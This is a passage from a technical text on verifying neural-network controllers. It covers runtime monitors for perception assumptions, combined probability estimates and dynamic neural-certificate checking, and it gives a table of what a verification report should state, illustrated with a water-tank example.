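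*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives such assumptions automatically for systems that use a neural network for perception. It analyses the rest of the system to compute the condition that the network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe. Proving that the network always meets this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks its outputs while the system runs.

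Some assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise, cannot be observed directly. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates. If a proof needs two independent assumptions and each holds with probability 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In tests on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, monitors that combined the estimates predicted safety violations better than monitors of individual assumptions. The combined estimate is only of whether the proof applies, so it is weaker than the proof itself.

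The method also needs a reasonably broad model. Ruchkin and colleagues note that if a proof assumes perfect sensors, a monitor will almost always report that the assumption is false. Its alarms are then no use for detecting danger.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the proof to run time. At intervals, its monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short horizon, and verifies a neural certificate, such as a barrier certificate, in that region. This avoids verifying the certificate over the whole state space in advance, but the monitor may find a problem only shortly before the system reaches it.

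### What to report

A reader needs six items to know what a result covers: the goal and unsafe sets, the plant and perturbations, the initial states, the number of steps, the arithmetic and the tool. The definition in *Closing the Loop* includes the first four. It leaves out the arithmetic because it uses real numbers, and it doesn't include the tool.

| Item | What to state | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
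| Formula | The exact formula and the meaning of each label | G ¬boost, where "boost" labels the upcoming action |
| Model | The plant's rules, every range or margin, what the controller observes, and the exact version of its weights | Next level x + a − d; pump adds exactly 2; d is 0 or 1 at each step; exact level observed; weights as defined in the first section |
| Initial states | Every starting state covered, including memory | x = 4; no memory |
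| Horizon | The number and length of steps, or "unlimited" | Unlimited |
| Arithmetic | Exact or rounded, and which implementation the result covers | Exact; also valid if every score has an error below 0.25 |
| Tool | Name, version, settings, time limits and anything left undecided | Breadth-first search by hand; four states, eight transitions, nothing undecided |

*Vancomycert* points out that tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 verify safety only over a finite time horizon, so calling a controller "verified safe" without giving the number of steps overstates the result.

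A label such as "4-bit network" isn't enough to describe the arithmetic. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) lists details it omits, including the number formats of the weights and of the values passed between layers, the precision of running sums, the rounding rule, and what happens when a number is too large to store.

A report of a failure should also include the counterexample and the result of the replay. A report of a pass should include the vacuity test, the result of checking a claim about the task and, if possible, something that another program can check. For the tank, the inductive invariant {4, 5, 6, 7} is enough, because anyone can check its four actions and eight transitions.
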